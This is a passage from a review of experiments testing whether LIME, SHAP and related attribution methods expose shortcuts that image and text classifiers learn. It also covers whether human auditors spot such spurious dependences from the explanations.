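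Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey (RGB 20, 20, 20), but failed when it was black. The two colours look almost the same, but with a black baseline, the irrelevant background pixels also differ from the baseline, so they can receive credit.

LIME passed or failed depending on how Zhang and colleagues divided the image into segments. Their measure combines precision, the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, with recall, how fully the explanation credits those pixels. With the Felzenszwalb algorithm, LIME failed at a threshold of 0.5. With Quickshift, it passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6. With SAM, a neural network trained to outline objects, it passed at both thresholds.

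These tests are better at revealing a method's faults than at confirming that it works. The images consisted of solid patches of colour, which SAM can probably separate more easily than a faint watermark on a photograph. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a network that counts pixels lacks many of a trained network's complicated responses.

### Segmentation and a real shortcut

A test in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) suggests that segmentation also affects how well LIME finds a shortcut in practice. The paper studied a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, many of which carry identification codes that reveal their class. Nobody planted these codes for the experiment, but earlier work had found that covering them substantially reduced leading models' accuracy.

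Telnoff and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the collection and explained its predictions for 60 documents. They ran LIME once with superpixels from SLIC, a common algorithm, and once with boxes that character-recognition software drew around the text. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important segment in 15 documents. With superpixels, the code was among the top five segments in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, so a user who saw only the top few segments would have missed it.

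They blame superpixels that merge the code with the blank page around it. That can't be the whole explanation, because if one superpixel contained the entire code, LIME would still remove the code by blacking out that superpixel, which should therefore score highly. Splitting the code across several superpixels seems a more likely cause, because a feature's score can shrink quickly under Garreau and Mardaoui's formula when several superpixels share it.

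The comparison somewhat favours text boxes, because Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 documents by the text-box results, which would have excluded any document where only the superpixels revealed the code. But text boxes also gave more consistent results. The rank correlation between repeated explanations of the same document was 0.93 with text boxes, 0.79 with SLIC and only 0.43 with Quickshift, which Zhou and colleagues used for LIME. LIME's poor results in the bird experiment may therefore partly reflect the choice of segments.

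Telnoff and colleagues also report that text boxes did better on *insertion*. This test starts with a black image, restores the segments in order of importance and measures how quickly the predicted probability rises. The result is weaker evidence because a mostly black image is unlike anything in the training data. When Zhang and colleagues made their hand-built network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, the correlation between the insertion test's ranking of explanation methods and the true ranking fell from 0.42 to 0.02.

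The tests above of LIME and SHAP on learned artefacts all used convolutional networks, so the results may not carry over to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods, including LIME and Gradient SHAP, on eight convolutional and transformer networks. They planted no artefacts, but they found that rankings of the methods on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. SHAP's advantage over LIME in the bird and X-ray experiments may therefore not hold for transformers.

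## Text classifiers trained on planted word shortcuts

An experimenter can plant a shortcut in text by inserting a single word, and LIME scores each word separately, so nobody has to decide how to divide up the input. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested LIME and several gradient methods this way in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, but not SHAP. Their classifiers were BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. Both are much smaller than today's large language models, so the results may not hold for those.

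### Planting the tokens

Bastings and colleagues copied randomly chosen texts, inserted made-up tokens at random positions, and labelled each copy according to its tokens, regardless of what the text said. Adding these copies made the original dataset 20% larger. In the examples below, "zorp" stands for the token linked to positive reviews, "blick" for the one linked to negative reviews, and "fenn" for a context token.

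| Shortcut | Example with a positive label | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "The plot drags and zorp the jokes fall flat" | "Zorp" means positive, "blick" means negative |
| Token in context | "The fenn plot drags and zorp the jokes fall flat" | The same, but only if "fenn" is also present |
| Ordered pair | "The zorp plot drags and the jokes blick fall flat" | Whichever of "zorp" and "blick" comes first decides the label |

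For the two-token shortcuts, the training data also included some of the original texts with only one of the tokens inserted and the labels unchanged, so that the model could learn that one token alone does not predict the label.

They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every model trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so only the planted tokens predicted the label. Learning the shortcuts lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

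For the token-in-context shortcut, these checks don't show whether the model uses "fenn". Every test text contained "fenn", so a model that ignored it and looked only for "zorp" or "blick" would also have scored 100%. Running the model on texts with "zorp" but without "fenn" would test this. The ordered pair doesn't have this problem, because both tokens appear in every test text and only their order differs.

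### How well LIME found the tokens

The main measure is *precision at k*, the share of the k planted tokens that appear among the k highest-scoring tokens, averaged over the test texts. k is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. The *mean rank* is the rank of the lowest-ranked planted token, also averaged over the test texts. If LIME ranks one token of a pair first and the other 40th, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 40. A perfect explanation of a pair has a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

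Bastings and colleagues used three datasets. SST2 contains film-review sentences about 20 tokens long, IMDB contains film reviews about ten times longer, and Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. The table gives precision for LIME with 3,000 altered copies of each text, made by replacing tokens with a marker for unknown words. *Gradient length* measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the list of numbers that represents a token, ignoring the direction of the effect. For Integrated Gradients, the table uses the baseline that did best on average for each model.

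| Texts | Shortcut | BERT: LIME | BERT: gradient length | BERT: Integrated Gradients | LSTM: LIME | LSTM: gradient length | LSTM: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Single token | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| SST2 | Token in context | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| SST2 | Ordered pair | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| IMDB | Single token | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
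| IMDB | Token in context | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| IMDB | Ordered pair | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | Single token | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity | Token in context | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Toxicity | Ordered pair | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Average | | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.88 |

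LIME found single-token shortcuts almost perfectly, even in long reviews, but when the shortcut was a pair of tokens, it often missed one. Gradient length was the best method for BERT and the worst of the three for the LSTM, while LIME did about equally well on both. LIME would therefore have been a fairly safe choice for an auditor who didn't know which gradient method suited a model, at least for single words. Small differences in the table mean little because each result comes from one training run.

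For BERT, LIME's average precision also depended on how it removed words. It was 0.83 with the unknown-word marker, 0.78 with BERT's marker for hidden words, and 0.76 when LIME deleted the words, as it does by default. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word marker worked best because, unlike the marker for hidden words, it appeared when BERT was trained on the task. For the LSTM, deletion and the unknown-word marker worked equally well on average.

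Using too few altered copies also lowered LIME's precision. For BERT on single tokens in Toxicity, precision was 0.67 with 100 copies and 0.98 with 1,000. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 copies with the same marker raised precision for BERT by at most 0.03 in any row.

### Where the missing token went

The mean ranks suggest that LIME often detected the second token but gave it a negative score. For BERT and the token-in-context shortcut, the mean rank was 7 on SST2 and 97 on IMDB. A precision of 0.88 on SST2 means that LIME missed a token in at most 24% of the texts. The other texts contribute a rank of 2 each, so in the texts with a miss, the lower of the two tokens must have ranked about 23rd or worse on average. An SST2 sentence has only about 20 tokens plus the two planted ones, so the missed token was at or near the bottom. The same calculation for IMDB gives 208th or worse, in reviews of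 roughly 200 tokens. If LIME failed more often on longer reviews, the missed token may have been somewhat further from the bottom on IMDB.

LIME puts tokens that count against the prediction at the bottom of its ranking. Gradient length has no sign, so it can't rank a token low for that reason. In a review that Bastings and colleagues use as an example, the word "eastwood" had the highest score by gradient length and the lowest by LIME. Ranking LIME's scores by absolute value might have removed much of its disadvantage on this shortcut.

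A negative score for the context token could even be faithful. Suppose BERT gives a text the following probabilities of being positive, depending on which tokens LIME leaves in.

| Planted tokens left in | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| "Fenn" only | 0 |
| "Zorp" only | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 |

Averaged over texts with and without the other token, "zorp" raises the probability by 0.7 and "fenn" lowers it by 0.2. LIME and SHAP would both give scores close to these values. But in the full text, "fenn" supports the prediction, since deleting it lowers the probability from 1 to 0.9. We don't know whether the trained models behaved like this. We could find out by running them on texts with only one of the two tokens.

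For ordered pairs, the missing token's calculated rank is about 9th or worse on SST2 and 95th or worse on IMDB. That could be near the middle of the ranking, where scores tend to be close to zero.

A likely cause of the misses is that LIME replaces about half the words in a typical copy, and the models may have treated a lone planted token in such a damaged text differently from one in a normal review. Other explanations seem weaker. The need for two tokens isn't enough, because Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives each word a score of almost ½ when a model outputs 1 only if both are present, which should put both at the top. It also doesn't seem to matter whether the rest of the text already supports the predicted label, because Bastings and colleagues got very similar results on texts whose planted label contradicted the original one. Sampling error probably contributes more in long texts,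 where any of hundreds of words could land in the top two, but tripling the number of copies hardly helped.

### The direct evidence on SHAP

Only one experiment seems to have tested SHAP directly on word shortcuts planted in training. In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) planted the shortcut by changing labels and leaving the texts unchanged. They picked two words at random from the vocabulary, found the training texts that contained both, and gave all of those texts whichever label was less common among them. For example, if the words were "cotton" and "candy" and most reviews with both were negative, they labeled all of those reviews positive.

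The researchers trained five kinds of classifier on film, phone and book reviews, including random forests, XGBoost and a small neural network. All used bag-of-words input, which records the words in a text but not their order. The researchers kept only classifiers that followed the planted rule on at least 90% of the relevant test texts, then measured how many of the rule's two words each explainer ranked near the top. For each classifier and data set, they explained 50 texts for each of five word pairs.

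A simple greedy method, which looks for the words whose removal changes the output most, usually ranked at or near the top. LIME and SHAP did better than it on decision trees, and the three did not differ significantly on logistic regression. SHAP did consistently badly on XGBoost, but not on random forests. Sippy and colleagues think this may be partly because they used the general version of SHAP instead of TreeSHAP.

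They found the greedy method's success surprising because the rule depends on an interaction between two words and the method ignores interactions. But deleting either word breaks the rule, so deleting words one at a time from the full text should reveal both. LIME and SHAP also use texts in which one of the two words is already missing, and deleting the other from those texts has no effect.

Ordinary words make the ground truth less certain than made-up tokens do. A classifier could follow the rule by using a word that often appears alongside "cotton", and an explainer that correctly showed this would score lower. Sippy and colleagues argue that this affects all explainers equally on average, so they use the scores only to compare explainers. With a single planted word, they found no significant difference between the methods. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt SHAP on word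 pairs in simple classifiers, but little evidence of how SHAP would do on BERT or anything larger.

### Actor names as shortcuts

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted shortcuts that could plausibly occur in real data. They edited film reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. Inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive reviews reduced the model's accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor's name into negative reviews reduced it from 70% to 33%.

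These drops are large but not total, so the model must have combined the name with the rest of the review, as it would with most real shortcuts. The made-up tokens, by contrast, completely determined the label.

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few *attention heads*, the parts of the network that carry information from one word to another. Heads in the last layers picked up the name and pushed the output towards its label. Disabling them reduced the average fall in accuracy from about 30 points to 6. From this, they developed a new explanation method, Head-based Token Attribution. For each important head, it multiplies the attention paid to a word by how strongly the information taken from that word favours one label over the other, then adds up the results.

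The comparison of the head-based method with LIME and Integrated Gradients used 1,000 positive reviews with either the "negative" actor's name or a random name inserted. LIME and the head-based method were about equally good at scoring the shortcut name above the random name, and both beat Integrated Gradients. The head-based method separated the two groups of scores by a wider margin relative to their spread, so a fixed threshold would be easier to set. It also needs only one run of the model per review, while LIME needs a thousand or more. The comparison did not include SHAP.

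This test is easier for LIME than precision at k because it compares names only with other names. If LIME always gave the shortcut name an attribution of 0.05 and random names 0.01, it would get a perfect score, even if ten other words in each review had attributions above 0.05 and an auditor never noticed the name.

One unedited review ended with the rating "4/10". The head-based method gave its highest score to "10", while LIME gave the rating little weight and ranked "vampire" first. Eshuijs and colleagues treat this as evidence for their method, since earlier work had found that models trained on these reviews often rely on ratings. But a head can carry information that later parts of the network cancel or do not use. Changing the rating to "9/10" and running the model again would show whether LIME had underestimated the rating's effect.

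### Removing a suspected shortcut

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this check. A language model reads training examples and proposes surface patterns that might be shortcuts, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label and tests whether the classifier depends on them. A second language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a third model checks that the meaning still fits. UNMASK then measures how much the probability of the suspected label falls. It confirms a shortcut if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant.

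The main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns associated with a label and confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained variant of BERT. Removing an overlap of more than two words between the sentences lowered the probability of "follows" by an average of 15 percentage points, and removing negation from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 8 points.

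A correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, but the pattern Ravuru and Srivastava cite as evidence for this is a poor example. It had the strongest association in the data and failed the test for both models, yet its average effect was a fall of 7.4 points, about the same as some confirmed patterns. It occurred in only 1% of the contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

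A removal test has several advantages over an attribution. It measures how one specified change to a mostly normal text affects the output, whereas LIME and SHAP average over many damaged texts and divide the credit among words. It can also reveal differences between two models trained on the same data, as it did with BERT and RoBERTa. It can even test shortcuts that highlighting words can't show, such as a second sentence more than 1.5 times as long as the first.

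However, a person or program has to flag a possible shortcut before rewriting can test it, and rewriting a text to remove a pattern usually changes other things too. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this, and add that they often removed several patterns at once, so each measured effect is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. For BERT on a collection of online comments, all ten suspected patterns passed the test when the researchers removed several at once, but only nine passed when they removed one at a time. Rewriting a text to the same extent while keeping the pattern would show how much of the effect comes from the rewriting.

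How a method removes a word also affects its result. For film reviews, UNMASK tested 13 patterns made up of words such as "superb" and "stupid", and confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. However, a rewrite that preserves the sentiment has to replace "superb" with a similar word, perhaps "wonderful", so the prediction should hardly change even if the classifier relied heavily on "superb". LIME deletes the word without replacing it, so it could faithfully give "superb" a high score. A null result in this test therefore doesn't show that a high attribution is wrong.

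### Inserted and deleted words inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP to features inside GPT-2 instead of to words. They extracted 32,768 features using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Most of these features are inactive in any given sentence. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a sentence's sentiment from the features, and used SHAP to explain the probe.

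One of their tests used pairs of sentences with a known difference. They either deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence or added a short clause such as "it was awful" to a neutral one. They then checked whether SHAP's scores for the edited sentence distinguished the internal features that had changed from randomly chosen ones. The AUROC was 0.79 for insertions but 0.52 for deletions, barely better than chance.

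Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each too little to detect. The background data may be a simpler explanation. Most features are inactive in most background sentences, so a feature that a deletion switches off barely differs from its background average and gets almost no score, like a missing watermark in an image.

Word-level SHAP usually has a more basic problem with deleted words, which get no score because they are no longer in the text. If a classifier had learned to rely on an actor's name, an explanation of a review without the name could not include it. The result for inserted words is harder to apply to word-level SHAP. The inserted words were genuine sentiment words, not shortcuts, and the scores were for internal features, so the 0.79 does not measure how often SHAP would rank a planted word first.

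In a wider comparison, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed 116 of the features one at a time and measured how far GPT-2's output moved between "wonderful" and "awful". The size of SHAP's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of these effects, and the signs did not match reliably. This comparison has a similar limit, because SHAP was explaining the probe, while the effects were measured on GPT-2's own output. If GPT-2 and the probe used the features differently, SHAP could have described the probe perfectly and still done badly on this measure.

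## Whether people can detect a spurious dependence from explanations

A faithful explanation helps an auditor only if the auditor draws the right conclusion from it. In the experiments above, the researchers had planted the artefact and knew where to look for it. An auditor usually has to notice an artefact without knowing beforehand whether there is one.

### The husky and wolf study

The best-known study of this problem is in the original LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

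Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw the classifier's predictions for ten photographs. The classifier got eight right, but it called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

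| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

If the 12 students who first mentioned snow did so again, 13 of the other 15 mentioned it only after seeing the explanations. That is a large effect, but almost half the students had mentioned snow before seeing any explanations. Snow is easy to see and name, and both of the classifier's mistakes pointed to it. A faint blur would be harder to notice, and so would a hospital tag that the auditor considers a normal part of an X-ray.

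The study also had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have thought of snow only because they had to answer the question again. And the students never saw explanations of a good classifier. If attributions tend to fall on whatever stands out in an image, as Clark and colleagues suspect, LIME might also have highlighted the snow for a classifier that ignored it, and the students might have rejected that classifier too.

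*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger set of experiments, with 1,150 online participants, that included another biased classifier of huskies and wolves. Participants studied examples and then tried to predict the classifier's decisions. To test whether explanations help only by making people pay more attention, some participants saw uninformative ones. They predicted the decisions less accurately than participants who saw no explanations, so attention alone can't account for a benefit, and a wrong explanation may be worse than none.

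Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues was closer to a real audit, because nobody had planted the shortcuts. They trained one classifier on the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, where header words such as "Posting" predict the class, and another on a version with many of these words removed. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out messages (94.0% to 88.6%), but the second was more accurate on web pages about the same two subjects (69.0% to 57.3%). Online workers who were not machine-learning experts saw explanations of both classifiers side by side, and most picked the second.

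In a follow-up, workers marked words they thought the first classifier should not use. Retraining without those words improved its accuracy on the web pages, and each round took a worker less than four minutes on average. These results are encouraging for text, where people can easily see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. But a worker comparing two classifiers only has to notice that one looks worse, while an auditor with a single classifier has to decide whether it is good enough.

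### Artefacts that the auditor doesn't know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and three colleagues tested whether explanations would reveal a spurious dependence to someone who didn't already know about it. Their example is an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. For the tests, they used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and trained networks on versions of each collection in which a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background marked one class.

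They tested each network by adding the artefact to clean images that the network had not assigned to the marked class. They called a network *spurious* if this moved more than 85% of those images into the marked class, and *normal* if none of the three artefacts moved more than 10% of images into any class.

The study did not test LIME or SHAP. It covered three other kinds of explanation:

- four attribution methods based on gradients, including Integrated Gradients
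- concept activation, which measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept that the user defines with example images
- training-example ranking, which looks for the training images that most affected the network's error on a given image

Adebayo and colleagues evaluated the attribution methods with three measures, each based on the structural similarity of two maps. The table shows their results for Integrated Gradients, the method most closely related to SHAP. Each cell lists the values for hands, knees and dogs, in that order.

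| Measure | Maps compared | Desired result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious network's map of an image with the artefact, and an ideal map that credits only the artefact | High | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.19, 0.17, 0.31 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal networks' maps of an image without the artefact | Low | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.24, 0.27, 0.35 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal networks' maps of an image with the artefact | Low | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.47 |

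In the known-signal results, the method could highlight a tag but not a blur. LIME might also struggle with a blur, because it fills patches with their average colour. This removes fine detail much as blurring does, so the network may still detect a blur in the altered image.

The normal networks' maps were also similar to the ideal map for a network that relies only on the tag. For Integrated Gradients on dogs, the similarity was 0.77, compared with 0.79 for the spurious networks. For plain gradients, it was higher for the normal networks (0.76 against 0.71). An auditor who saw a highlighted tag on a dog photograph could therefore hardly have told which kind of network produced the map.

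Some of that credit may have been faithful, because the check on normal networks counts only changes in the predicted class and would not detect a tag that only lowered a network's confidence.

The cause-for-concern measure simulates an auditor who has only clean images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the maps don't reveal a dependence on an unknown tag. A similarity of about 0.35 doesn't clearly support this, since it means the two networks' maps differed a good deal. But the maps of two normal networks with different starting weights might differ just as much, and comparing them would show how much of the difference comes from the tag. In any case, the engineer in the example has no normal network for comparison.

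### What 200 participants concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. The attribution method was SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The table gives the median ratings.

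| Explanation | Not told: normal network | Not told: spurious network | Told: normal network | Told: spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been warned did not conclusively reject the spurious network with any method. Among those who had been warned, only the users of concept activation conclusively rejected it. That method requires the user to choose which concepts to test, so it helps detect reliance on a tag only if someone already suspects the tag.

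The explanations did seem to raise some doubt, though. Among people who were not warned, those who saw SmoothGrad or concept activation gave the spurious network a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4, while those without explanations gave both a 4. But a neutral rating of 3 would probably not stop anyone from using the network. One-point differences also deserve caution, because people who were warned but saw no explanation rated the spurious network higher than the normal one.

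### Information that people may not notice

An auditor can miss a shortcut because the explanation contains no sign of it or because the sign is hard to see. Cardozo and colleagues designed Explainer Divergence Scores to measure how much information about the shortcut the explanation contains. The scores use the classifier described earlier, which predicts from a single explanation whether a network relied on a planted artefact.

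The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average error, measured in bits, is

1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of the two kinds of network. D is 0 if both kinds produce the same range of explanations equally often, so the classifier can only guess. D is 1 if they never produce the same explanation. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so the published score is simply the classifier's accuracy, with 50% as chance.

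The maps from Integrated Gradients were even more revealing for pictures of three-dimensional objects than for the flat shapes discussed earlier. Overall accuracy was 100% when the artefact was a square in the corner, 99.6% for a stripe and 98.7% for noise. Accuracy was at least 98% even for images that had no artefact and did not belong to the class linked to the artefact. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person.

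This suggests that a program trained on enough known cases could sometimes find shortcuts that people miss. But the classifier may have recognised some other effect of training on altered images rather than reliance on a shortcut.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with the three measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. Maps of random noise scored 0.97 on the known-signal measure and 0.996 on the cause-for-concern measure, while Cardozo and colleagues' own method correctly scored them at about 51%. But Adebayo and colleagues had found that random images typically have a similarity well below 0.1. The results probably differ because the formula for structural similarity includes small constants, which push the result towards 1 when the values in both maps are tiny. The scores may therefore depend on how the researchers scaled the maps, so comparing them between studies is risky.

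### Simulated users

User studies are expensive, so some researchers replace the participants with a program. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with product reviews, to which they added ten artificial features that correlated with the class only in the training and validation data. Each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other in those data, but in 10% of both classes in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests with almost equal validation accuracy but test accuracies at least five percentage points apart.

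The simulated user looked at explanations of some validation reviews, distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the forest whose predictions depended less on those features. It picked the better forest more often with LIME than with greedy word removal. But it recognised every artificial feature it saw, which people find difficult.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used neural networks as simulated users. Each network received the information a participant would see and learned from labelled examples to answer the same question. In one task, it had to decide whether a census dataset contained two redundant features, meaning that they carried the same information. Each question included 1,000 rows with the income model's predictions and, in most conditions, explanations. The table shows how often the simulated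 user was right, where guessing would give 50%.

| Share of rows in which the features were redundant | SHAP | LIME | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 57% | 58% |
| 30% | 78% | 57% | 57% |
| 50% | 88% | 55% | 54% |
| 70% | 97% | 55% | 55% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 55% | 59% |

SHAP clearly helped, while LIME was no better than the predictions alone. SHAP's explanations must therefore contain usable information, but LIME's may too, because a simulated user can miss information that is there. The simulated user that saw the rows without explanations scored only 59%, even though two columns matched in 90% of the 1,000 rows, which anyone who calculated their correlation would notice.

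A simulated user also can't show whether a person would think to look for the fault, pay attention to the right chart or read it correctly. Chen and colleagues intend their method to select which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

They ran such a test with a fault closer to a shortcut. In the training data, they replaced the ages of some people who earned more than $50,000 with the average age of 38, so being 38 became a sign of a high income. They recruited 20 online workers for each type of explanation and showed them charts of 1,000 explanations at a time. The workers answered 15 practice questions with feedback, then 15 test questions without it.

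| | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| LIME | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 67% | 41% |

The simulated users ranked the methods correctly but were far more accurate than the people. Even with SHAP, the workers missed the fault or raised a false alarm in a third of the questions, although they knew that some systems had a fault and they had practised finding it. Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which 11 data scientists explored a model with SHAP and an interpretable model. Four of them mentioned the altered ages, and three mentioned redundant features.

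LIME sometimes helps people more than SHAP does. Asked whether increasing a feature would raise the model's output, people were right 69% of the time with LIME, 41% with SHAP, and 49% without an explanation. A positive SHAP score means that a feature's current value raised the output relative to the background. In pilot studies, many participants wrongly took a positive score to mean that a higher value would raise the output further, after reading a more detailed definition of the scores.

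### Recent studies of LIME and SHAP

More recent studies give little reason to expect that explanations will help people find unknown faults. Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, asked 21 people, mostly computer science students, to use LIME and SHAP to check whether a model of Californian house prices worked as intended. He had planted two faults in the data. He replaced the median income in a quarter of the rows with high house prices, and swapped the labels of longitude, one of the most important features, and the number of households, one of the least important.

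Two participants using SHAP found one of the faults, as did one using LIME. Yet the participants reported that they understood the model well and had confidence in it. The sample was small, and because every participant saw explanations, we can't tell whether LIME and SHAP helped. The swapped labels also don't test faithfulness, because the explanation would have been correct about the model's inputs and wrong only about their names.

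People do better when they already know what kind of problem to consider. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people, few of them experts, explanations of a model that recommended loans to men more often than to women. The first set of surveys compared six types of chart, including LIME's bar chart and two SHAP charts. Participants understood the model best with LIME's chart, closely followed by the SHAP charts. In general, the better people understood the model, the more bias they perceived and the less they trusted it.

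This is how explanations should work when a model is biased, but participants had strong hints besides the explanations. The survey asked them directly whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, and one scenario showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex and received opposite decisions. Kaufman and colleagues used the same contribution values in all the charts to isolate the effect of the design, so LIME's narrow lead doesn't show whether its scores are more faithful.

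They found that the design alone could change people's judgement. Explicitly showing the size of each feature's effect made people perceive more bias. The increase was small, at 0.22 standard deviations, so about 56% of the time a person who saw the explicit version would perceive more bias than a person who did not. Other changes to the design made the bias less noticeable and increased trust, even though the model was just as biased and people understood it about equally well.

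Extra information can have the same effect. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people its predictions with different amounts of accurate but unhelpful detail, such as overall accuracy and profiles of similar candidates. Participants who saw the most detail agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other groups. Nobody identified that it used only race and gender, and only three people came close.

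Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature attributions, so their experiment is not evidence against LIME or SHAP. Marginal SHAP would have given every feature except race and gender a score of exactly zero, which should have made the problem much easier to see. But real dashboards often show attributions alongside the kind of detail that made these participants more trusting. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 interactions between people and AI systems that used Shapley-based explanations, and found that common measures of explanation quality did not match how well people made decisions. Choosing an explanation by its score on these measures could therefore encourage people to follow the model without improving their decisions.
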